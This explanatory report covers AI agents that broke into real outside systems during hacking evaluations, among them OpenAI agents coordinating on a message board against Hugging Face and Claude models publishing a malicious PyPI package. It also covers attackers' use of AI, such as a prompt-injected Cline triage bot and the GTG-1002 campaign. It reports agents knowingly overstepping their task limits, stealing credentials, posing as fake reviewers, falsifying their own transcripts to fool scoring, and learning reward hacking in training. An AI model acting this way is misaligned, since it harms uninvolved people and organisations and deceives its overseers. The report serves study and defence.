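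### Answers or scoring rules?

OpenAI believes the agents were looking for the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues think most of them were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

Within hours of the first message, agents on the board had a way to work out the correct flag for any task without breaking into the target. They didn't think this would be enough, because they expected OpenAI to use a second AI system as a judge. They had read about this judge in the paper by Wang and colleagues, where it reads the transcript and fails any agent that got the flag by a route other than the intended flaw. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI didn't use it, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The break-in resulted largely from this mistake about the scoring rules.

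The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier attempts at the test, which might show how the scoring worked. To measure this, the investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new arrivals, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring or getting access to it | 97 |
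| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining credentials or systems that all the agents could use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to give each agent one main motive, it labeled about 60 as seeking information about the scoring and about 30 as seeking solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they warn that the two motives are often hard to separate because a record of someone else's attempt could contain both a solution and a clue about the scoring.

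The scoring explanation is still better supported. Many of the agents were already confident that their task had no solution, so an answer key would have been little use to them. OpenAI's account fits the cheating it usually sees in training, which is mostly finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files, but the account doesn't include a count of how many of these agents were looking for answers.

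Many agents had no clear plan. The first agent to run a command on a Hugging Face server had reasoned that other agents' failed attempts might still contain something new, and that it had plenty of budget left. The break-in doesn't seem to have taught the agents anything useful about the scoring. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, partly for this reason and partly because many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 UTC. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents' control ended those runs, but couldn't find out what.

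### Did the agents know they were out of bounds?

Under its instructions, each agent could use only the intended flaw and would fail if it used anything else. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognised that they were going beyond their instructions, and found none that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue, citing "task impossible, peers doing it".

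The sample is small, and a chain of thought may not reveal everything that drives a model's behaviour, but the quotations make it unlikely that the agents simply misunderstood their instructions.

One agent noticed that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, judged this to be malicious activity and decided to stay away from it. Others took part but held back from some actions. One had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and left those functions alone, although it went on using its other stolen credentials. Another found a way to send email and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third agent vetoed this on the grounds that it would be manipulating a real person. That agent had found the 14 leaked user tokens and uploaded the first malicious dataset, so it apparently regarded deceiving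 a researcher as worse than breaking into a company's servers.

Of the 533 agents already on the board before the attack started, over 90% joined in. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of warning a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no obvious way to report anything and didn't look for one.

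Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, apparently more to fool the automated scoring than human readers. The investigators found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts.

### OpenAI's explanation from training

OpenAI calls the incident an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents. To find out where the behaviour came from, it used AI models to review the reasoning and actions of agents in past training runs.

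One proposed cause is that training had rewarded shortcuts. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that appear to succeed, which makes the model more likely to act the same way again. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not see. It found a way to copy the hidden original, and the grader rewarded the perfect match. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the internal research model, and that attempts to probe systems outside the task increased during one of them.

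These trends fit the idea that the rewards taught the model to cheat. But other things also change during training, such as the model's general ability, which makes it better at finding ways around a problem. OpenAI doesn't report training a similar model without the faulty rewards, which would test this directly. It also points out that users often want clever shortcuts, so it can't penalise all of them.

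OpenAI also blames persistence, which it had deliberately trained into the internal research model. The evidence here is closer to an experiment, because OpenAI gave agents different amounts of reasoning and found that those with more were more likely to join the message board. But an agent that runs longer has more time to come across the board, whatever its training. The internal model accounted for 95% of the agents involved, but this doesn't show that its training was the cause, because the share also depends on how many of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests ran on each model.

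The third cause is other agents' messages. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and it thinks they extended this habit to channels that nobody had approved. In rare cases, agents had already improvised such channels during training and earned rewards for it. In the one training run that OpenAI analysed, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. The internal research model had also been in training while the earlier message board was active, so it may already have learned to use one.

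The timing supports this explanation. About 20% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face until one of them showed that it could read files from the company's servers, and the share then rose to over 90%. The messages clearly spread the attack. It is less clear that they changed what the agents were willing to do, because most were already looking for a way to cheat when they reached the board. Running the same tasks without a board would help to separate these two effects.

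The outside investigation didn't test any of these causes. OpenAI had excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and the investigators couldn't run the internal research model. OpenAI has since encrypted that model and says its own researchers can't use it either. This is a sensible precaution, but it means nobody can currently repeat the tests on the model that did most of the damage.

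### The hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the short, generic instructions it gives research models with its customer setup, which has fuller instructions to stay within bounds and a different harness. OpenAI says the tendency to break into other systems "can drop over 100x" with the customer setup.

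In one part of its report, OpenAI calls this result preliminary and attributes the drop to the setup for Codex, its coding agent. Elsewhere it attributes a drop of the same size to the ChatGPT setup. It doesn't give the number of runs or the rates being compared. A fall from 50% to 0.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.01% are both hundredfold, but the second would take well over 10,000 runs to measure. The phrase "can drop" may also mean that the effect was smaller in some conditions.

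If the result holds up, the model's instructions and tools strongly affect this behaviour. The model would still behave as before if somebody ran it with the research setup, so the result doesn't show that the tendency is gone.

A hundredfold cut also might not be enough when agents share what they find. It would reduce the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack to seven, and a single agent found the leaked tokens and made the first malicious dataset. But seven agents would have had far fewer helpers, so the damage could fall by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's published result doesn't settle this, because it concerns how often models break in, not how far a group of them would get.

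### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report, and it gave feedback on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. Their private version contained more than 100, so many of the published passages are paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

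A second problem is that AI agents did most of the reading. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and three people couldn't read 1,300 of them in six days. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and checked selected passages themselves. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free credits. The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. For example, when it described the draft change to Hugging Face's private code, it didn't make clear that the agent had given the change a deceptively harmless description. The investigators found no sign that the model lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

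This weakness affects some findings more than others. The estimates of how many agents used the board are well supported, because the investigators traced individual messages to the agents that wrote them. The findings about the agents' motives depend much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. If it judged the agents too generously, there was probably more deception than the report describes.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first message boards in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

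Critics argued that the investigating team was too small and should have used a model that had no part in the attack. Some objected that a company shouldn't be able to call a report independent if it can edit the report and decide whether to invite its writers back. Others thought the investigators should have withdrawn when they couldn't see how the agents first began to cooperate, which these critics considered essential to explaining the attack.

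The investigators answer part of the criticism by saying that, under the limits they had agreed to, the origins of the behaviour were a separate question. OpenAI also invited them back twice when they said their data was incomplete. The investigators also accept part of the criticism. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

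## What have other AI agents done to outside systems during tests?

OpenAI's announcement that its agents had broken into Hugging Face led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The break-ins occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

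All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises. Like ExploitGym, they hid a flag on another machine, but they set the task in a fictional scenario. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Claude therefore had an open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited flaws to get online. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that guard Anthropic's products against misuse.

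### The malicious package on PyPI

Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its fictional network with instructions for new employees to install a particular Python package. The package didn't exist on PyPI, so the model decided to publish one under that name, so that the fictional company's computers would install it and give up their credentials. This is close to slopsquatting, except that the name came from a document instead of a coding model. The plan would have harmed no one in a sealed test, and Anthropic thinks it may have been the intended solution.

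Opening a PyPI account took most of the session. The model needed an email address, and to get one it looked for a phone number, but it couldn't find the money to pay for it. Eventually it found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. It had settled on its plan within about 70 actions but didn't publish the package until around action 1,400 of 1,881.

PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic's first account described only one of them, a security company's scanner. In September, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it believed all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages on isolated machines to check them for malware. So no ordinary developer is known to have run it, probably because few people had any reason to install a new package with that name.

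It still did real damage. One scanner leaked its company's credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. The company had nothing to do with the test, and the model had no prior information that it existed. The session reached its limit while the model was preparing another package.

### Did the model think it was in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). Its main reason was that Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as simulated. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged.

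Six weeks later, Anthropic conceded that it shouldn't have relied only on the model's statements to make such strong claims about what the model believed. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the output came from a real system about 1% of the time.

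The researchers also restarted the model from points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Adding signs that the target was real, just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it kept acting outside the test stayed at about 45%. Telling it outright that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route.

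Reminders of the task's limits soon lost much of their effect. The model stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had worked for three turns since the reminder.

These results make an honest misunderstanding hard to believe, since the model could read the evidence correctly and the evidence changed what it said much more than what it did. But they don't prove that it knew the truth. Anthropic found no sign that it was aware of misleading anyone, and the researchers' tools for examining its internal state gave only weak hints of unspoken doubt. The restarted runs also began after the model had left its intended environment, and the reminder experiment suggests that a model tends to continue whatever it has been doing.

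### Anthropic's other three incidents

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its fictional target had almost the same name. In four runs, the model failed to get the flag from the intended target, found the real company's website and broke in. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account.

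The model recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but it generally assumed the company had agreed to take part. When the researchers replayed the attack and added a notice to the site's output forbidding access, the share of replays in which the model acted against the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were read-only. An explicit ban from the operator reduced the share to zero. Anthropic's prompt had not specified which systems the model could attack, so adding a sentence or two might have prevented the incident.

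A test environment shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for a replacement, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into machines belonging to outsiders. It stopped on its own when it recognised a real company's name. Anthropic first presented this as an encouraging sign, but when researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would take 13 stretches before the model was more likely than not to have stopped (1 − 0.945¹³ ≈ 52%). If the same cause kept it going every time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

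On 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the July search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model identified the task as impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it found an outsider's machine, read a password stored there, gained administrator access and looked at one person's personal information.

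A working way to quit might have prevented some of this. When the researchers gave the research model a penalty-free command for abandoning a broken task, it used the command in every replay that began just after its target went down.

After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Irregular's tests have also led to incidents involving models from Meta and Google.

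### The open-source maintainer who refused the code

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gives them internet access and turns off the developers' filters to see what a capable attacker could do with the models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July.

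Mythos 5 took 17 of those out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't independent. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one long effort. It left public offers of collaboration on GitHub, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind.

That agent decided to solve its challenge through a supply-chain attack, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes. It researched the maintainers of a real open-source project and sent them a pull request containing malicious code. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. *UK Cyber Test*, a summary by the security company Socket, adds that the agent then used a second GitHub account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the change and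 found it safe. It also sent five file transfers under invented names, two with malicious contents. AISI couldn't establish whether anyone opened them.

The maintainer refused the code after another GitHub user recognised malicious instructions in a related post, ran the code in an isolated container and warned the maintainer. Running the code briefly let the agent execute commands inside the container, but it found no credentials there. The fake reviewer resembles the accounts that pressed Lasse Collin to hand over XZ Utils, although whoever ran those accounts was far more patient and Collin had no such warning.

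AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI was not monitoring the tests as they ran.

AISI attributes part of the behaviour to its own mistakes. In some runs, a badly written prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But some agents went beyond what was permitted even with the correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It declined an interview with Scientific American, but it plans to have METR review the case.

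### METR's 44 incidents

METR was already collecting cases of this general kind before July. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44, gathered for its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR included only cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

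METR graded each case on deception and on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. It found elements of both in 25 cases. In five, the agent's concealment could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs.

The number 44 is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating and kept only the most interesting. The number also can't be used to rank companies, because 21 of the 24 public cases come from the system cards that Anthropic publishes about its models, and a company that published less would have fewer entries. Many cases don't involve anything like a break-in. For example, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* mentions agents that fabricated results.

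The list is still useful because METR believes most of the 24 public cases happened during real use. Agents evidently exceed their instructions outside tests, though not necessarily by attacking strangers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no agents that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

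### How the test incidents compare

In the table, "off" means that the developer's filters against misuse weren't running. Anthropic's models still had their safety training.

| Test | Model | Safeguards | Internet intended? | What the agents touched | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: package | Claude Mythos 5 | Off | No | PyPI, 15 scanners and a security company's database | PyPI's systems removed the package; Anthropic found the run in July |
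| Anthropic: similar name | Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Off | No | A company's credentials and user records | Anthropic, in July |
| Anthropic: lost target | Unreleased research model | Off | No | Outsiders' machines and cloud accounts | Anthropic, in July |
| Anthropic: failed exit | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | No | An outsider's machine and one person's data | Anthropic, in August |
| AISI | Claude Mythos 5; GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | Yes | An open-source project, its maintainer and other people | A GitHub user and the maintainer spotted the code; AISI's monitoring caught the traffic |

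The agents attacked outsiders while trying to finish a hacking task, not because they set out to harm them. They had no clear limits on where they could look, and most had run into trouble on the permitted route. The victims rarely helped to uncover the break-ins, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed anything.

The incidents are poor evidence about ordinary use, because the testers had told the agents to hack something and had turned off the filters that might have stopped them. Anthropic reports that the filters on its released models would have blocked its three July cases almost at once, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. An ordinary request to fix a bug wouldn't contain that clue, but the filters still flagged more than 40% of turns in each case when Anthropic ran them on the models' actions alone.

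Claude Code's automatic check on risky actions is closer to what a developer would rely on. It would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because those looked so much like a normal exercise. One of Anthropic's internal monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

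The incidents can't be used to calculate a rate for tests either. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total includes every run in which Claude might have got online, and nobody has published how many of those had an open connection. Other developers and testers may also have cases they haven't looked for. Anthropic searched only after OpenAI's announcement, and its first search missed one.

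## How have criminals and states used AI against developers?

Unlike the agents in those tests, which harmed outsiders while trying to finish an exercise, criminals and state-backed groups attack developers on purpose. Security companies and AI developers have reported that these attackers have used AI to write or disguise malicious code, turn a developer's own AI assistant against them, and run much of a break-in. The evidence is uneven because an AI company can read what its customers asked a model to do, but it is hard to tell from a finished piece of malware who or what wrote it.

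### Amazon's findings on a North Korean group

On 29 July 2026, according to MeriTalk, Amazon linked four attacks on npm packages to one group that works for North Korea. Amazon corrected a detail on 11 August. The group, which security companies call Sapphire Sleet or BlueNoroff, among other names, mostly steals money.

AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* describes three attacks in which the group deceived a trusted maintainer and then published an update containing malicious code. The first, in March 2025, targeted typo-crypto, a package with few downloads, and Amazon thinks it was a rehearsal. The group attacked debug and chalk in September 2025 and axios, which had more than 100 million downloads a week, in March 2026. Amazon cites an estimate by Wiz that the debug and chalk attack reached about one in ten cloud environments within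 two hours.

Amazon has medium confidence that one group was responsible, based on the servers that controlled the malware, similar methods and reused code.

The same post discusses attackers' use of generative AI in general but gives no example of AI-written code from this group. Some coverage, including Udinmwen's *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (2026), blurred this distinction. Separately, SC Media's *Amazon attributes axios, debug, chalk NPM attacks to DPRK’s Sapphire Sleet* reports that the group has used AI to help invent people for its fake remote-worker schemes, and that OpenAI has closed accounts belonging to it. It is plausible that the group also used AI for the packages, but this evidence doesn't show that it did.

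The reused code points slightly the other way. Amazon warns that attackers can use AI to make each copy of their malware look different. If this group had done so thoroughly, Amazon would have had less evidence linking the attacks.

### What are signs of AI authorship worth?

Reviewers used to catch many malicious packages by their broken English, thin documentation, or odd functions repeated across packages. AWS says attackers can now generate thousands of lines of tidy, well-commented code, with convincing documentation, a plausible change history and an invented maintainer. Clumsiness is therefore a less reliable warning than it was. Tidy code isn't a sign of AI, though, because competent programmers also write it.

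Suppose, as a made-up example, that an investigator assumes AI wrote half of all malicious packages, and that tidy comments appear in 90% of the AI-written ones and 60% of the others. Finding tidy comments then raises the probability of AI authorship from 50% to only 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. A careless leftover, such as part of a chatbot's reply pasted into the file, is much better evidence. If such leftovers appear in 5% of AI-written packages and 0.1% of the others, finding one raises the probability to 98%. Not finding one lowers it only to about 49%, since most AI-written packages wouldn't contain one. Investigators can therefore sometimes confirm AI use from the code but can almost never rule it out, which makes AI-written attacks very hard to count.

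AI companies' records are better evidence, and Anthropic's show that many banned accounts used Claude to develop malware. But a company sees only what its own customers do and may never learn where a program ended up. To show that AI wrote a particular package, someone would have to match the published code with a conversation in which a model produced it, and Amazon's post contains no such match.

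Amazon describes other changes in how attackers hide their code. Some split a malicious program across several packages that each look harmless, or store the decryption key elsewhere so reviewers can't read the encrypted part. Others write code that stays inactive when it detects a security company's sandbox. Attackers can do all of this without AI, though AI may make it easier.

Amazon also expects attackers to hide instructions in packages to persuade AI reviewers that the code is safe. Hackerbot-claw had already tried something similar on ambient-code's reviewer in February.

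### The Nx attack: malware that asked for help

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of the Nx build tool. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) estimates Nx's use at 4.6 million weekly downloads, while Nx's own account gives about 6 million weekly installations.

*S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) describes a break-in that needed no AI. Nx had a workflow that checked pull request titles and ran with the project's permissions. The attackers put commands in a title, and the workflow ran them. The workflow's token could also change the project, because Nx still had GitHub's old default setting. GitHub had made read-only access the default for new projects in February 2023 but had not changed existing ones. The attackers used the token to replace a script on a separate branch, started the publishing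 workflow there, and obtained the npm publishing token. They then deleted the branch and the records of the run.

The packages the attackers published ran a script during installation that searched the victim's computer for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The script also tried to get AI tools already installed there, including Claude and Gemini, to help with the search. It then uploaded what it found to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

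Kurmi (2025), writing for StepSecurity, calls this the first documented case of malware using such tools for reconnaissance and theft. Gooding and colleagues more cautiously call it one of the first. The attackers probably tried it because an assistant can recognise a secret in a file that a fixed search would miss, and because a developer may already have given the assistant permission to read the whole disk.

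It's unclear how much the assistants added. Strumpflohner says only that the malware "attempted to use" them, and the script could collect many secrets without them. The AI was at "executes" on the scale of autonomy, because the attackers wrote the request in advance and the assistant carried out one step.

GitHub disabled the attackers' public repositories at 09:00 UTC on 27 August, but Wiz's *s1ngularity* estimates that they had been exposed for about eight hours. From the following afternoon, an attacker used stolen GitHub tokens from the leak to make over 5,500 private repositories public in about ten hours, affecting more than 400 users and organisations. A simple script can manage that rate of around nine repositories a minute, and Wiz saw signs of a single automated process.

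Nx says the malicious versions were available for four hours, while Kurmi says just over five. They lacked provenance, a signed record of which workflow built a package. Its absence helped Nx work out that they hadn't come through its normal process, but npm still installed them.

### The issue title that steered a triage bot

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read each new bug report and wrote a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands on the build machine. A stranger could therefore put instructions in a report's title and have Claude carry them out.

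Claude had little access to the project, but its workflow shared a cache, a store of files kept for reuse, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly versions. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), an attacker who got Claude to run their code could plant files in that cache, which the publishing workflow would later load, exposing its tokens. Limiting Claude's permissions therefore wasn't enough to protect those tokens.

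Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, according to *Clinejection*, his account under the name adnanthekhan. He made the flaw public on 9 February, 39 days after his first report, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

Someone else had already found the flaw. Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted bug report from an archive of GitHub activity, as described in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. An account called glthub-actions, spelled with an L to resemble an official GitHub name, had opened the report at 03:51 UTC on 28 January. Its title contained a description of a performance problem, followed by an instruction for the assistant to install a helper package first. About five minutes later, the account closed the report and changed its title to "user error". The original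 wording closely followed that of Khan, who had been testing the flaw on a public copy of the project.

Cline made a second mistake on 9 February, when it deleted the wrong npm token while replacing its credentials. The page it used to check its work showed no active tokens. The next day, Khan received an anonymous message from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials. He forwarded it to Cline, which replied that it had cancelled everything. On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

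The compromised Cline release was identical to the previous one except that it also installed OpenClaw, the agent program that hackerbot-claw used later that month. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) counts about 4,000 downloads before Cline withdrew the release. The number of affected developers was probably lower, because one machine can download a package several times and automated systems download packages without installing them. Some reports nevertheless treat the figure as 4,000 infected machines.

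Rizwan describes the added program, OpenClaw, as harmless because it is a legitimate project. Likhith disagrees, since OpenClaw runs in the background with wide access to the user's files, and older versions had a serious flaw. The attacker's version of Cline installed the latest OpenClaw release, which probably didn't have that flaw. Still, nobody who installed Cline had agreed to run a second agent, and the attacker could have used the same token to deliver real malware.

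Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration. The same account had tested a similar weakness the day before on a project that the company New Relic had set up for such tests. The harmless payload fits this theory. But publishing an altered program to real users without permission goes well beyond ordinary security research.

The attacker probably got in through the bot, but the public evidence for this is circumstantial. Khan noticed suspicious failures in the publishing workflow between 31 January and 3 February, a few days after the title was planted, but described the bot only as the most obvious route. Bargury couldn't recover the attacker's deleted code. Rizwan mostly explains what an attacker could have done and cites no log showing that Claude followed the instructions in the title.

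The attack would have been possible. In Khan's copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instructions in every attempt. Ambient-code's reviewer, running on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused hackerbot-claw twice later that month. The newer model may resist such tricks better, but it was also asked to alter the project's front page and approve the change, which looks more suspicious than a routine step like installing a helper program.

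Rizwan concludes that when a bot can run commands and reads text from strangers, any GitHub user can run commands through it. Cline removed its bot and now publishes without stored tokens. It already used trusted publishing for its usual releases, so the old token was a second, unguarded way to publish.

Attackers may target AI coding assistants more often as registries become stricter. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026) describes a review by the security company Intel 471, covering the ten months to June 2026, that found attackers already probing the configuration files of tools such as Cursor and Claude Desktop. Developers who carefully check new packages might not think to check those files.

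### GTG-1002: how much of the work did Claude do?

GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group, gave AI a much larger role. It targeted technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. There's no report that it tampered with packages, but Claude tried stolen credentials on companies' container registries. An attacker who can change the images stored there can attack everyone who runs them.

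According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a person entered a target into a program the group had built, which divided the attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms carrying out defensive tests. People approved the move from looking for weaknesses to attacking them, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take.

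Anthropic bases its estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on the pace of activity, the number of requests and the pattern of work. At its peak, the group sent several requests a second, but an ordinary program could do that too. Anthropic's records of the requests are therefore better evidence, but it has published only a description of them.

The percentage also depends on what counts as work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The person's share of the time was between about 1% and 14%. That leaves out the group's program, which took a lot of human effort to build. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*) that building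 it was the hardest part. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed about ten people, and said it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". But once the program was built, the group could use it to attack another target with little extra effort.

Claude also made the attackers' work harder because they had to check its results. It exaggerated findings, reported credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic reported roughly 30 targets and confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, though CyberScoop's article opens by describing at least 30 breaches.

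Sceptics objected that outsiders couldn't check the account. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as the addresses of an attacker's servers) that let other organisations search their own records for the same intruder. He added that the methods were off the shelf and already detectable. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* similarly objects that other possible victims couldn't find out whether the group had attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories.

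Jen Easterly, former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up compared with standard tools, and how often people had to step in. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes harsher critics. Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else does.

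Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model when the company could watch what the group did. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen. But it may just have wanted the best coding agent available, and its cover story about defensive testing suggests that it was trying to avoid detection, at least for a while.

The criticisms weaken the claim that the campaign was new more than the claim that Claude did most of the steps. Anthropic says the group relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, so Beaumont's point about methods doesn't contradict its account. But only Anthropic can verify the percentage of steps it attributes to Claude. The company benefits from being seen as both powerful and vigilant, though it also has a commercial reason to play down the misuse of its product.

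Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, and break-ins tied to the criminal group ShinyHunters. CyberScoop also reports Anthropic's conclusion that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. But Anthropic based this on people it caught misusing Claude, and the most skilled state hackers may have escaped its notice by using private models or hiding better.

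### Is AI behind the wave of package attacks?

Attacks on packages became more frequent and larger in 2025 and 2026, while AI tools improved quickly. The public evidence supports a connection between the two in only a few cases.

| Attack | AI's known part | First detection | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Malware tried to use victims' AI tools to find secrets | Users alerted Nx | 4 to 5 hours |
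| Cline, February 2026 | Attackers probably got in through an AI triage bot | 14 minutes | About 8 hours |
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | None reported | About 11 minutes | npm removed it soon afterwards |
| GitHub campaign, November 2026 | None reported; it stole keys to AI services | Not reported | Still under way when researchers analysed it |
| Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026 | None reported | Within 3 minutes | 38 minutes at most for the first version |

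Tensorlake is the latest known victim of Shai-Hulud, a worm, or self-copying program, that has attacked npm repeatedly since 2025. The worm steals a developer's publishing token, lists the packages that the token can change, and tries to publish infected versions of them. A few lines of code can make the decisions involved as well as an AI could. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the October version also looked for the configuration files of AI development tools, but it doesn't report any sign that AI wrote or directed the worm.

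Tensorlake sells isolated environments for running AI agents, but these gave no protection because the worm ran when a developer installed Tensorlake's package on their own machine, before any agent had started. The worm might also wipe a victim's home directory if they cancelled a stolen GitHub token, so researchers advise removing the worm before cancelling tokens.

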